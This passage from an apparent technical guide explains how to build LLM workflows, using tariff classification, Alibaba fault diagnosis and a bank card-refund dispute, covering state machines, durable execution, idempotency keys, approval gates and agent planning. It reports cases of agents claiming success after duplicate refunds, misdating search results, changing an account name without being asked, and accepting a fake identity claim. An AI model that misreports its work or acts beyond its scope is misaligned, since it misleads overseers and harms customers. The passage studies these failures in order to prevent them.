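In customs work, the structure of the rules can suggest where one step should end and the next begin. Importers must give each product a code from the Harmonized System, an international list that more than 200 customs administrations use. The first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Notes attached to a chapter can exclude a product or give one heading priority over another. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, found that a model asked for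 the whole code at once often gets one aspect right, such as the material, and overlooks the rule that overrides it. Their workflow has six stages:

1. The model turns the product description into fixed attributes, such as material, form and use.
2. A search retrieves about forty headings.
3. The model reads the text of those headings and keeps about ten.
4. Code loads the notes that apply to the ten, and the model keeps three, dropping any that a note excludes.
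5. The model chooses a subheading.
6. The model ranks three final codes, with arguments for and against each and the relevant notes quoted word for word.

One test product was a plastic film for phone screens. With a single prompt, the model often classifies it under "other articles of plastics". At stage 4, the model has the rule that a specific heading takes precedence over a general one, and it picks the heading for self-adhesive plastic film. A customs officer can use the quoted notes to check whether the rule supports the code, which is a separate question from whether the code is correct.

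The researchers tested the workflow on 632 products using the model Qwen3.6-plus. It ranked the correct heading first for 75.0 per cent of them and in the top three for 91.5 per cent. For subheadings, the figures were 64.2 and 78.3 per cent. The products come from a benchmark introduced in *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which also tested agents that planned their own searches. The best of these, running on GPT-5, got 72.1 per cent of headings and 62.4 per cent of subheadings right. The workflow's lead is two or three points, but the models differ, and sampling error on 632 products is more than three points either way. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the fixed stages made classification more accurate.

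Dividing the work into steps did make the errors easier to find. The workflow put the wrong heading first for 158 products. In 35 of those cases, the search never retrieved the right heading. In 102, the right heading got through stage 4, but the model ranked another above it. From this breakdown, which a single large prompt would not have provided, the engineers can see that they should work on the ranking before the search.

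The accuracy figures also depend on whether the benchmark's answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues had a second model and then a customs expert examine the 226 products where the workflow's subheading differed from the official answer. They judged the workflow's code better supported in 96 cases and the official code in 34. They considered another 83 open to dispute and found faulty data in 13. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8 per cent, but counting the 96 and the 13 as correct gives 81.5 per cent. The audit covered only disagreements, so it could only raise the score, and the same corrections might have raised the free agents' scores too.

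### Two deployments at Alibaba

Qiu and colleagues report on two workflows in daily use, both for diagnosing software faults. In each, code fixes the path and calls the model twice per incident, and an engineer reviews the draft report before anyone acts on it. (They also tested the design on a travel-planning benchmark, which a later section covers.)

The first workflow handles servers that have run out of memory. To find the cause, it takes a heap dump, a copy of everything the program holds in memory. This freezes the program for a moment, which users notice if the server is still handling their requests. As a precondition, the server must already be out of the pool that receives traffic. After the company added this precondition, the number of dumps taken on servers in use fell from about six a quarter to none.

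The second workflow sorts crash reports from an Android app. It stops and hands the case to a person if it can't match the crash to a place in the source code. It also doesn't draft a ticket if it finds no recent code change that could have caused the crash. False-positive tickets fell from roughly 30 per cent to 8 per cent.

These are the company's own rounded before-and-after figures, and the paper says they don't come from controlled experiments. The drop in heap dumps is unlikely to be chance, because at an average of six a quarter, a quarter with none would occur about once in 400. The cause is also clear, since the code blocks the command. The ticket figure is harder to interpret because some crashes that used to produce a bad ticket now go to a person. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many, so part of the improvement may be work shifted to people.

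They came closer to testing cause when they removed individual guards. Without one check, the memory workflow received no findings but still reported a nonexistent leak. Without another, the crash workflow pointed to a file that did not exist. The paper does not give the number of runs, but both failures show how a model call can produce a confident answer without any basis unless code first confirms that there is something to analyse.

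Writing the contracts took relatively little effort. The two workflows have 332 and 290 lines of code. Of 53 workflows that the company tracked, more than 90 per cent passed a basic test and a review within five rounds of work between a person and an AI assistant. Some that took longer had contradictory business rules, which the owners had to settle before anyone could write the code.

### How large a step should be

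A step is too large if it contains a decision that the bank would want to check before anything else depends on it. If one step covered everything from reading the message to writing the refusal, its trace would show only the message and the letter. If the refusal was wrong, a reviewer could not tell whether the model had misread the message, picked the wrong type or misapplied a condition. Two other signs that a step is too large are that its failures have unrelated causes, and that repeat runs of a case follow the same path through the workflow but end in different verdicts.

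Steps can also be too small. The bank might split the contract above into five calls that extract the complaint, classify it, choose the evidence, judge it and write the reason. For the smashed parcel, the first call records "not received". The fourth call, which doesn't receive the customer's message, finds the courier's proof of delivery and returns "not supported". Every entry in the trace looks reasonable given its input, but the bank wrongly refuses the customer. An engineer can detect this problem by looking for a fact that appears early in the trace but is missing from the input of the step that needed it. Repeated look-ups of the same record and a high share of "unclear" verdicts also suggest that the steps are too small. The engineer can confirm this by rerunning the failed step with the full message. If the verdict is now right, the step lacked context.

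Small steps also let errors add up. Five calls that are each right 98 per cent of the time give a correct result in only about 90 per cent of cases, if their errors are independent and no check catches them.

Good places to divide the work are where code can test something, where permissions change, or where a person has to act. Classifying the dispute and judging the evidence use the same text and read-only tools, and no bank rule requires a check between them, so it is sensible to start with both in one step. Drafting the letter belongs in a separate step because it has to wait for the eligibility result. The bank should split the first step only if traces show verdicts that apply the conditions of the wrong dispute type, or if the definitions become too long for the prompt, as the tariff's notes would be. Even then, the classifying call can pass on its two or three best candidates, as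 the tariff workflow does, so that a later step can correct an early mistake. A later section reports the measured effect of splitting a conversation into nodes.

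## Running the steps from an external workflow

A step contract covers one piece of model work. A workflow engine, which runs outside the model, has to start the steps in the right order, keep the state of each case for the days it may take, and continue correctly after a server fails. It also records what happened.

### State machines, graphs and BPMN diagrams

A state machine describes a case by its position. A state is a named position in which a case can rest, such as "awaiting approval". A transition is a permitted move from one state to another, and a transition condition is what must be true for that move. When a check returns a result or a deadline passes, the engine looks for a transition out of the current state whose condition holds. If it finds none, the case stays where it is. The card dispute needs five working states and three final ones (Paid, Refused and With staff):

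| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Identity check passes | Identified |
| Received | Identity check fails | With staff |
| Identified | Eligibility check passes, total at most €500 | Ready to pay |
| Identified | Eligibility check passes, total above €500 | Awaiting approval |
| Identified | Eligibility check fails | Refusing |
| Identified | The assessment step fails or returns "unclear" | With staff |
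| Awaiting approval | The approver agrees | Ready to pay |
| Awaiting approval | The approver refuses and gives a reason | Refusing |
| Awaiting approval | Two working days pass | Awaiting approval, with a second approver |
| Ready to pay | The payment service confirms the refund | Paid |
| Ready to pay | The outcome is still unknown after three attempts | With staff |
| Refusing | The letter gives the recorded reason | Refused |
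| Refusing | The third draft still lacks it | With staff |

"Total" means everything the bank has paid or is about to pay on the dispute. Only two rows lead to "Ready to pay", and a case can reach either one only after passing an eligibility check. A reviewer can confirm the refund rules by reading these few lines, as long as the refund tool works only in the "Ready to pay" state.

A state machine is poorly suited to parallel work. If the bank wants to search the courier's records, the merchant register and its own ledger at the same time, it needs a separate state for each combination of finished and unfinished searches, eight in all. In a directed graph, nodes are steps and edges show which step may follow which. A node can wait until all the steps before it have finished, so the graph needs only three nodes for the searches and one more to join them. An edge can also have a condition,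 as a transition does. The tianpan.co blog post *When Workflow Engines Beat LLM Agents* gives AWS Step Functions as an example of an engine that runs state machines, and Apache Airflow, which runs scheduled data jobs, as an example of one that runs graphs. Other engines, such as Temporal, run the steps in the order set by ordinary program code.

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) adds standard symbols, so the people who own a procedure can read the same diagram the engine executes. Boxes are tasks, diamonds are gateways where the path splits or joins, circles are events such as an incoming message or an expired deadline, and arrows are sequence flows. In the dispute, a diamond would represent the €500 question, and one of its paths would lead to a task assigned to a person. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, note that traditional BPMN engines have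 trouble with unstructured data and ambiguous decisions. A bounded step that calls a model can handle these, because the engine then only has to read the field the step returns.

A diagram controls a process only if an engine executes it. Borman and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia built a system that converts BPMN diagrams into agents. It turns the diagram's logic into written instructions, and the finished agent then picks its tools in an agent loop. The bank's process owners would see the same diagram whether an engine executed it or a model read a description of it, so a reviewer should ask which of the two happens.

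### Routing by rule and routing by model

Some conditions in the table compare recorded facts. A tester can cover "total above €500" with amounts such as €499.99, €500.00 and €500.01. Other conditions depend on a model call. If the bank gives each type of dispute its own branch, the model's classification determines which branch a case enters. The model can only choose among branches that a programmer wrote, but it can still choose the wrong one. To test the classification, the bank needs a sample of messages whose dispute types are known. It should count each kind of error separately, because treating fraud as a double charge leaves a stolen card active, while the opposite mistake only blocks a card unnecessarily.

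Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes an early Salesforce refund agent that relied on a model to check identity. When an engineer testing it typed "my very valid and very verified email", the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. In the company's current design, a case moves past the identity step only when a verification function returns success. Mui also warns that a hard-coded decision tree breaks when a customer phrases something in a way its programmers did not foresee. So rules suit facts held in records, and a model suits free text.

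A model that routes cases can be small. Salesforce uses specially trained models of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters. Mui reports that many routing decisions take about 50 milliseconds but gives no error rate. Even at that speed, the model is still choosing the route.

The bank can limit the damage from a wrong route in a few ways. If the model's answer is not on the list of branches, code can send the case to staff. Code can also overrule the model when a fact settles the matter, as in a content-moderation example from Temporal where hard rules override a model's verdict. Each branch can also begin by checking a fact that should be true of its type of case. The "charged twice" branch would first look for a second charge in the ledger and, if there was none, send the case back to be reclassified.

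### Surviving a crash

The €640 dispute may wait a day for its approver, and the server handling it may restart in the meantime. Engines deal with this by a technique called durable execution. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains it with a pizza order, and the same sequence applies to the dispute:

1. The workflow code runs on a server until it needs something from outside, such as an identity check, and issues a command for it.
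2. The engine writes the command to a permanent log, starts the work, and adds the result when it arrives.
3. The server crashes. When the task overruns its time limit, the engine passes it to another server.
4. The second server runs the workflow code again from the first line, with the original input. Whenever the code issues a command that the log already contains, the engine supplies the recorded result and does not repeat the work. This is replay.
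5. Once the code has passed the last entry in the log, its commands take effect again.

Here is an invented log for the dispute, with a crash between approval and payment:

```
 1  Mon 09:02:11  case opened       dispute D-118, payment P-77
 2  Mon 09:02:13  identity check    passed
 3  Mon 09:02:41  model call        not received; supported; evidence 2, 3
 4  Mon 09:02:42  eligibility       passed
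 5  Mon 09:02:42  approval asked    €640.00, case file version 1
 6  Tue 14:26:05  approval given    M. Keller, for version 1
 7  Tue 14:26:06  refund started    €640.00, key D-118/refund
                  --- server crashes ---
 8  Tue 14:26:36  refund timed out  no result recorded
 9  Tue 14:26:37  refund started    €640.00, key D-118/refund, attempt 2
10  Tue 14:26:38  refund completed  receipt R-902, paid Tue 14:26:06
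```

After the crash, the second server reads the results of lines 2 to 6 from the log, so Keller does not have to approve the refund again and the engine does not call the model again. The receipt in line 10 shows that the first attempt had already paid the customer, but the crash prevented the engine from recording the payment.

Replay works only if the workflow code issues the same commands in the same order every time. Temporal's documentation gives an example of a failure in a report program that draws a random number. On the first run the number is 84, so the program starts a timer. During replay the number is 14, so the program skips the timer, and the engine stops because the command does not match the log.

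A model call could cause the same failure. If the replay called the model again and the verdict came back as "unclear", the code would send the case to staff, although line 6 holds an approval. Even if the verdict stayed the same, different wording would be a problem, because the file would contain an assessment that Keller never saw. So the engine has to treat the model call as outside work, record the output once and reuse it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) rightly notes that replaying an existing log is deterministic, while running the agent is not. Durable execution therefore gives the bank traceability but does not improve repeatability.

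Running an agent on a workflow engine does not by itself take control away from the model. *Of course you can build dynamic AI agents with Temporal* (2025), a post by the company that sells the Temporal engine, contains a workflow that is an agent loop. The company describes such an agent as deterministic in execution but "not predetermined". A bank that is told a system "runs on a workflow engine" therefore knows that the system can survive a crash, but still has to find out whether the model or the workflow code chooses the next step.

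### Paying once

After the time-out in line 8, the refund request may never have reached the payment service, the service may have paid but its reply got lost, or the request may still be on its way. The log cannot be used to tell which happened, because paying and recording the payment are two operations, as *L3M* (2026) points out about its own design for running agents, and a crash can happen between them.

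The obvious precaution is to check the customer's account first and pay only if the refund is missing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine models on simulated services that lost, delayed or duplicated requests. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first and repeated the action in just 0.5 per cent of runs. When the request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56 per cent of runs, because the check found nothing and the original request arrived later.

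Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. If the request never arrives, the client must eventually resend it to finish the task. If the request is instead delayed until after that point, the client has seen exactly the same things, so it still resends and the service acts twice. The proof also applies to a workflow engine. Waiting helps when the limit is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to exactly one action in 99 per cent of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84 per cent.

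An idempotency key lets a client retry a request safely without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. The client attaches the key, an identifier, to the request. The service acts on each identifier at most once and returns the original result if it receives the same identifier again, as in line 10. In Li's tests, offering keys on every action that changes something cut the rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the bank should not rely on an agent's report to discover a double refund.

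The engine, rather than a model, should therefore create the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a small model continue 17 runs in which an agent's code had failed partway through. Without keys, 6 of the 17 continuations did something harmful. When the model chose the keys, 5 did, because it tended to give a repeated operation a new key. The pilot used one model and one prompt, so it doesn't show how a stronger model would do, but the bank has no reason to take the risk. If the engine computed the key from the content of the request, two genuine refunds of €640 to the same customer would get the same key, and the service would pay only one. A key made from the dispute number and the name of the step avoids both problems. The bank should also ask how long the payment service stores each key, because a retry after that time counts as a new payment.

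If a service doesn't accept keys, the engine should stop automatic retries when an outcome is unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with limited permissions, uses this rule. The case resumes only after a person or program has established what happened, for instance by comparing the ledger with the payment service's records. The dispute's state machine applies the rule by moving the case to staff after three attempts.

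When a later step fails permanently, the bank may need to reverse earlier ones. A compensating action is a planned step that offsets a completed one, such as unblocking a card that the fraud branch had blocked. Programmers call a workflow that pairs its steps with such actions a saga. The engine must determine which steps took effect before it reverses any. Poor clean-up can itself cause damage. Of 30 harmful recoveries in Trofimov and Novikov's larger sample, 4 deleted data unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier.

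Compensation also can't always undo a step's effects. The bank can debit a mistaken refund, but the customer may have spent it, and nobody can unsend a letter. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) concludes that an irreversible effect may need control before it happens. So payments and letters belong as late in the workflow as the rules allow, after every check that could stop them.

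### The human approval gate

The approval gate is a state that the case can leave only after a person has recorded a decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several commercial systems work the same way. The agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information, and resumes on an explicit, recorded decision.

What the person sees determines whether the decision means anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval request showed a command without its effect. A request that reads `refund_dispute("D-118")` would have the same fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary of the action, a sign of how reversible it is, the relevant context, and buttons to approve, reject or modify.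 For the dispute, the screen could show:

- the effect: "Pay €640.00 to the card ending 4417. Paid so far on this dispute: €0.00. Hard to reverse."
- the customer's full message and the courier's record
- each eligibility condition with its result, and a label on the parts that came from a model
- the deadline, and what happens when it passes

The approver should read the message before the model's verdict, because the screen will otherwise suggest the answer.

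While the case waits, the engine has to freeze the amount, recipient, evidence and assessment shown to the approver. The log above does this with a version number. If the customer writes on Monday evening that a neighbour has brought the parcel round, the engine withdraws the request, reruns the assessment and asks for approval of version 2. Before paying, the refund code confirms that the approval matches the current version and repeats the checks whose results can change, such as whether the merchant has already refunded the customer. If the approver changes the amount, code should apply the eligibility conditions and the limit to the new figure.

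An approver who refuses a request must give a reason, or the bank breaks its fourth rule when it writes to the customer. The engine can enforce this by rejecting a "no" with an empty reason field. If the approver doesn't respond, the engine should neither pay nor refuse the request. After two working days, the state machine passes it to a second approver, and the case keeps waiting.

The harder problem is that people can start approving requests out of habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on individual lines fell by 22 per cent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers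 were not becoming more lenient in general. But the study had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and better code would justify more approvals. The reviewers who shifted most towards approval also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests, but does not prove, that they were reading less carefully. Nobody has shown that refund approvals follow the same pattern, but the bank would be unwise to assume that they don't.

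Asking reviewers less often is probably the best remedy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every routine request draws on. If the bank sent every €30 refund to the person who approves the large ones, the €640 case would get less attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to judge the output, and keeping the role away from anyone who benefits from an approval, such as an employee with a target for closed disputes. The bank can also include a few test cases that should be refused and count how many the approvers catch, which measures their attention more directly than approval rates do.

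### Context that follows the call tree

In LLM-as-Code, which Qi and colleagues presented in June 2026, the workflow consists of ordinary functions, some of which call a model. Its novelty is mostly in the rule for what text each model call receives. A plain agent loop sends the whole history with every call, so the text grows with the number of steps. LLM-as-Code sends the full text of the functions that led to the call, but only a one-line summary of each finished call beneath them.

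In the dispute, a function that handles the case (A) calls a function that assesses the claim (B). B makes one model call to read the courier's records (C), then another to judge the evidence (D). While C runs, its context includes A and B. When C finishes, B keeps a single line from it, such as "courier recorded a delivery on 3 March". D's context then includes A, B and that line, but not C's search.

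As a rough illustration, suppose that forty calls each add 500 tokens. In a single running history, the fortieth call has 19,500 tokens of earlier text in its context. In a call tree, a call with two functions above it has their 1,000 tokens plus the summaries. Even if every earlier call left a 20-token summary in its context, the summaries would add less than 800 tokens. Qi and colleagues say the depth of the call tree limits the context. This is true of the full text, but summaries still accumulate when one function makes many calls in a row, so a very long loop would need a summary of its summaries.

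The rule's weakness is that a one-line summary can leave out a fact that a later call needs, as with the neighbour and the smashed parcel. The full record stays in the log for auditors, but later calls don't receive it. The bank could have each call return fixed fields and evidence numbers along with the summary, and give the judging call the original message.

The workflow can also grow while it runs, because a model's answer can trigger a function that makes further calls. Qi and colleagues contrast this with engines such as Temporal, which they say fix the composition of steps in advance. The agent loop in Temporal's own post suggests that the contrast is smaller than they claim. A practical advantage of Qi and colleagues' functions is that testers can replace the model's reply with fixed text and check what the surrounding code does with it.

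### Salesforce's Agent Script

Agent Script, on general release since February 2026, is Salesforce's language for defining customer-service agents. This account relies solely on a Salesforce article, which gives no measurements. The company says its earlier product left every decision to a model. As a result, the same request could follow different steps on different days, and even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls. Agents also forgot which steps a customer had completed and repeated them, and there was no fixed procedure to show auditors.

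An Agent Script file mixes logic instructions, which run as code, with prompt instructions, which trigger a model call. A compiler turns the file into a graph, which a state machine executes. The main safeguard is the `available when` clause, which removes a tool from the list the model receives unless a stated condition holds. In the article's bank transfer example, the model does not receive the transfer tool until code has checked the accounts, the limit and the balance. Code also fills in the accounts and the amount from stored values. The bank could likewise withhold its refund tool until the log contains a passed eligibility check and any approval the case needs. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that satisfies such a condition, because that would bring back the uncertainty the condition is meant to remove.

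The article is frank about several traps:

- The code placed before the model call runs on entry, after every tool call and after every new message from the customer. A payment placed there would go out repeatedly.
- The code placed after the model call does not run at all if a tool's output goes straight to the customer. A final check placed there can silently disappear.
- A tool stays available after use until code closes its gate, so the model may call it again and again.

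The transfer example has another risk that the article does not mention. When a customer exceeds the limit, the agent offers to split the sum into several transfers. That may be fine for a technical limit on single transfers, but a bank that copied the pattern for refunds would let customers avoid its approval rule by splitting the amount.

Agent Script is also less of a fixed workflow than its name suggests. A model usually decides which part of the agent receives a request, and within that part it chooses among the tools whose conditions for use are met.

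### What an external workflow costs

A case that the designers did not foresee, such as the shop that trades under another name, goes to staff. *LogAct* (2026) makes the related point that durable engines assume someone has already defined the control flow and compensating actions. The bank should record why each case goes to staff, since the list shows how much work the workflow leaves to them and which branch to add next.

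Each added branch also means more testing. If foreign currency, joint accounts and partial refunds by the merchant can occur in any combination, testers face eight variants of the dispute. With ten such exceptions, there are 1,024. Testing every path is still feasible for processes of moderate size. Borman and colleagues covered all the paths through ten invented workflows, the largest with 52 nodes, using about 100 test cases per agent on average. For larger processes, it often costs the bank less to send a rare exception to staff than to add it to the graph. The bank can also let a model handle some of the variety inside a bounded step, which leaves the graph unchanged.

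Changing the workflow is awkward because some cases are always halfway through it. Suppose the bank inserts a fraud check before the approval step on Tuesday morning, while the dispute awaits approval. After the crash, the new code issues the command "fraud check" where the log has "approval asked", and replay stops. Temporal's engine keeps retrying until someone repairs the code. The bank can let old cases finish on the old code, which means keeping both versions running, or add a version marker that makes the new code skip the fraud check for cases that began before Tuesday. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, caution that such a marker declares the change compatible, but the engine cannot check whether it is.

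They also note that durable engines compare the order of commands with the log but not the content sent with each one, so they miss changes to that content. If the bank corrects a faulty prompt in the assessment step, replay still returns the old assessment for every case that has passed the step, and reports no problem. This is right for the audit trail, since the approver saw the old assessment, but the bank has to find the affected cases itself and decide which to assess again. Jiang and colleagues' solution stores a fingerprint of each call's input and stops the run when a replayed call no longer matches. They built it for workflows that a model writes and repairs, where 22 repaired runs reused 258 completed calls without repeating any. A bank could add the same check to code written by people.

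When rules change, someone has to decide which version applies to cases already under way, because no workflow engine can determine that. If the bank lowers its approval limit from €500 to €300 on Tuesday, a €400 refund that reached "Ready to pay" on Monday will go out without an approver, unless someone has decided that the limit on the date of payment applies rather than the limit on the date of the check.

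## Letting the model plan and choose its tools

Suppose the €640 payment is for a year's software subscription, and the customer writes, "I already paid for this." The workflow treats the case as a double charge and searches for a second payment on the same card. It finds none, so the case goes back for reclassification and ends up with staff. An agent that plans its own steps might get further. Here is an invented trace, starting after the identity check:

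```
1  look up payment    P-77: €640.00, card ending 4417, 3 March
2  search payments    card 4417, same merchant: nothing else
3  search payments    all cards, same merchant: P-61, €640.00,
                      card ending 2093, 27 February
4  look up card       2093: replaced in January, existing
                      subscriptions can still charge it
5  compare payments   P-61 and P-77: different subscription numbers
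```

The customer has two subscriptions to the same service, one of them under an old card number. The model chose the wider search in line 3 after the program put the empty result from line 2 into its next prompt, and no designer had written that step in advance. The agent can now call the eligibility check, request approval for the €640 and tell the customer about the second subscription, which would otherwise charge them again next year.

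Once the bank has seen such a case, a programmer can change the workflow to search all of a customer's cards. Planning is therefore most useful for cases that nobody at the bank has seen yet.

### Four ways to organise the planning

The trace above comes from a plain agent loop. Builders also use three other arrangements, often in combination.

| Arrangement | What the model decides | What it sees | What ends the run |
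|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-and-act loop | The next action, afresh in each round | The task and everything that has happened so far | A reply without a tool call, or a cap on rounds |
| Plan, then execute | The whole list of steps before the first one runs | The task and the tools when planning; the current step and earlier results when executing | The last step on the list |
| Replanning | The remaining steps, after a surprise | The task, the old plan and the results so far | The last step of the latest plan, or a cap on new plans |
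| Lead model with workers | How to divide the task, and whether the answers are good enough | The lead sees the workers' reports; each worker sees its assignment and its own tool results | The lead's final answer, or a cap on the whole run |

Yao and colleagues introduced the reason-and-act loop as ReAct. Each round adds a thought, an action and an observation to the history. Between lines 2 and 3, the thought might be "No second payment on this card, but the customer may have had another one." This thought changes nothing at the bank, but it becomes part of the prompt and makes a wider search more likely. The method is still in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists ReAct in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* among the programs it uses to give models tools and run the loop. The loop's weakness is that it keeps no list of remaining steps, so a long run can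 leave out the eligibility check without the history looking incomplete.

In plan-then-execute, the model first writes all the steps, and a program then works through them, calling a model where a step needs one. The bank can have code or a person check the plan before it runs and reject one that pays the refund before the eligibility check. But the model writes the plan before it has seen any evidence. A plan to search card 4417 for a second payment and refuse the refund if there is none would lead to the wrong result even if the program followed it exactly.

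A plan also has to account for which steps depend on others. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as support staff for a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. One task asked for the customers who had ordered a recalled product. The order search accepted only a product ID, so the model had to look that up first. Two of the weaker models, Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium, skipped this step and put the product's name in the ID field.

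Replanning lets the model rewrite the remaining steps when a result doesn't fit the plan, but something has to detect the mismatch first. Code can trigger a new plan after an error or an empty result, but it can't detect a normal-looking result that undermines the plan, such as a record showing that the bank replaced a card in January. Asking the model after every step whether the plan still holds catches more of these results but requires many more model calls.

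In another task from the same study, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the right sequence of calls, got an empty result and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

With delegation, a lead model writes assignments for worker models, and each worker runs its own loop. One worker could search the bank's payments while another reads the merchant's cancellation terms, and neither fills the other's context with search results. But the lead receives only what the workers report. If its assignment said "look for a second payment on card 4417", the worker would correctly report that there was none, and the lead might refuse the claim without any information about the customer's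 old card. The bank should therefore keep the workers' full traces. It should also cap the total number of calls as well as each worker's share, because a lead that keeps starting workers could otherwise exceed any budget.

### How a description becomes a call

Before each model call, the program adds a description of every available tool to the prompt. The shop in Ritchie and colleagues' study used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A similar description for the bank, slightly simplified, might look like this:

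```
name:         searchPayments
description:  Find this customer's card payments
parameters:
  merchant    text
  card        last four digits; leave empty to search all cards
  limit       whole number, default 10
```

The model fills in these parameters when it calls the tool, and a program checks their types before running the search. The model doesn't see the code behind the tool, so it has to plan from the description. If the bank left out "leave empty to search all cards", the model might never find the payment on the old card, even though the tool could have searched for it.

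Models can also choose a suitable tool and misuse it. One task in the shop asked for customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tier who had high-priority support tickets. Nova 1 Pro searched the tickets with "gold" as the customer ID. GPT-4o found the right customers but entered "high" as the ticket's status, although there was a separate field for priority. Code can reject "high" as a status if the field has a closed list of values. If the ID field accepts any text, the program has to check that the customer exists to catch an error like "gold".

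The prompt gets longer as the number of tools grows. If each description takes 150 tokens, ten tools take up 1,500 tokens and two hundred take up 30,000. Sending all two hundred descriptions in each of 20 rounds would take 600,000 tokens, before any reduction from reusing stored prompts. Choosing a tool also gets harder when several have overlapping purposes, such as refunding a payment and reversing it.

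Ritchie and colleagues gave every model the same tools and instructions, so their results show how much models differ, but not how quickly errors rise with the number of tools. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 completed 61 per cent of the 150 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 40 per cent and Nova 2 Pro 27 per cent. The older Nova 1 Pro had completed 4 per cent. A designer should test a planner with all the tools it will have in use, because its performance with five tools may be a poor guide to its performance with fifty.

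Grouping tools by stage keeps the list short. Another option is to give the model one tool that searches a catalogue and loads only the descriptions it finds. This saves space, but if the search misses the right tool, the model will plan without it.

### What failures look like in a trace

Planners fail in a few recurring ways, and each leaves a different sign in the trace. The examples in the last column are invented.

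| Failure | Sign in the trace | In the subscription dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | An action without an earlier pass for the same case | A refund call with no eligibility result for P-77 |
| Repeated action | Two calls with the same effect, often after a time-out | Two refunds of €640 under different keys |
| Success reported before verification | A claim in the final message that no tool result supports | "We have refunded you", with no receipt from the payment service |
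| Plan abandoned after one bad result | An error or empty result, followed directly by a final answer | A refusal straight after line 2 |
| Action outside the authorised scope | A call that worked but that neither the task nor the rules allowed | The agent cancels the old subscription without asking |

Code can search traces for skipped checks and repeated actions, because both depend on which calls ran and in what order. A false report of success is harder to find, because someone has to compare the final message with each call's arguments and results. In one shop task, the system prompt gave the date as September 2025 and the user asked for orders from the last week of August. Kimi K2 Turbo searched August 2024, then presented the results as orders from 2025.

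An abandoned plan is easy to overlook because its trace is short and tidy, much like that of a simple case. To catch these cases, the bank could pull every refusal that follows an empty search and have staff repeat the search using a different method.

An agent can act outside the scope because it misreads a message. One shop customer asked for a graphics card under $900 and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." She was telling the agent how to find her account, but GPT-5 took this as an instruction and tried to change the name on the account. In a bank, the same mistake could alter a customer's record before the dispute had begun. A later section explains how to block such calls.

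Some errors don't show up in an agent's trace. GPT-5 had to decide which support tickets in the category "other" were really returns. One customer wanted a refund because their son had used the card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. A refund for delivered goods means a return, but GPT-5 retrieved the ticket and didn't flag it. Every call in the trace was correct, so only someone who read the message would have noticed the mistake.

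Ritchie and colleagues sort the failures they found into a hierarchy of five abilities: tool use, planning, adaptability, staying faithful to the facts, and common sense. Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, while stronger models failed mostly at staying faithful to the facts and common sense. If that pattern holds, a bank that moves to a better model will see fewer malformed calls but will have to spend more of its review time reading the agent's work. The evidence for the hierarchy is fairly thin. It rests on expert evaluators' interpretation of failed runs, and the researchers left counting the failures at each level for later work. Surge AI both built the test environment and carried out the study.

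### How reliable models are over long tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, now the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve predicts those success rates. They measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can run unattended.

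A model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons can be far apart. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes in December 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, the figures are at least 16 hours and about 3 hours, though Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours.

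Even four times in five is far too low for paying refunds. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The shape of the curve gives a rough idea, though. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length:

```
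odds of success = (50% horizon / task length) ^ k
```

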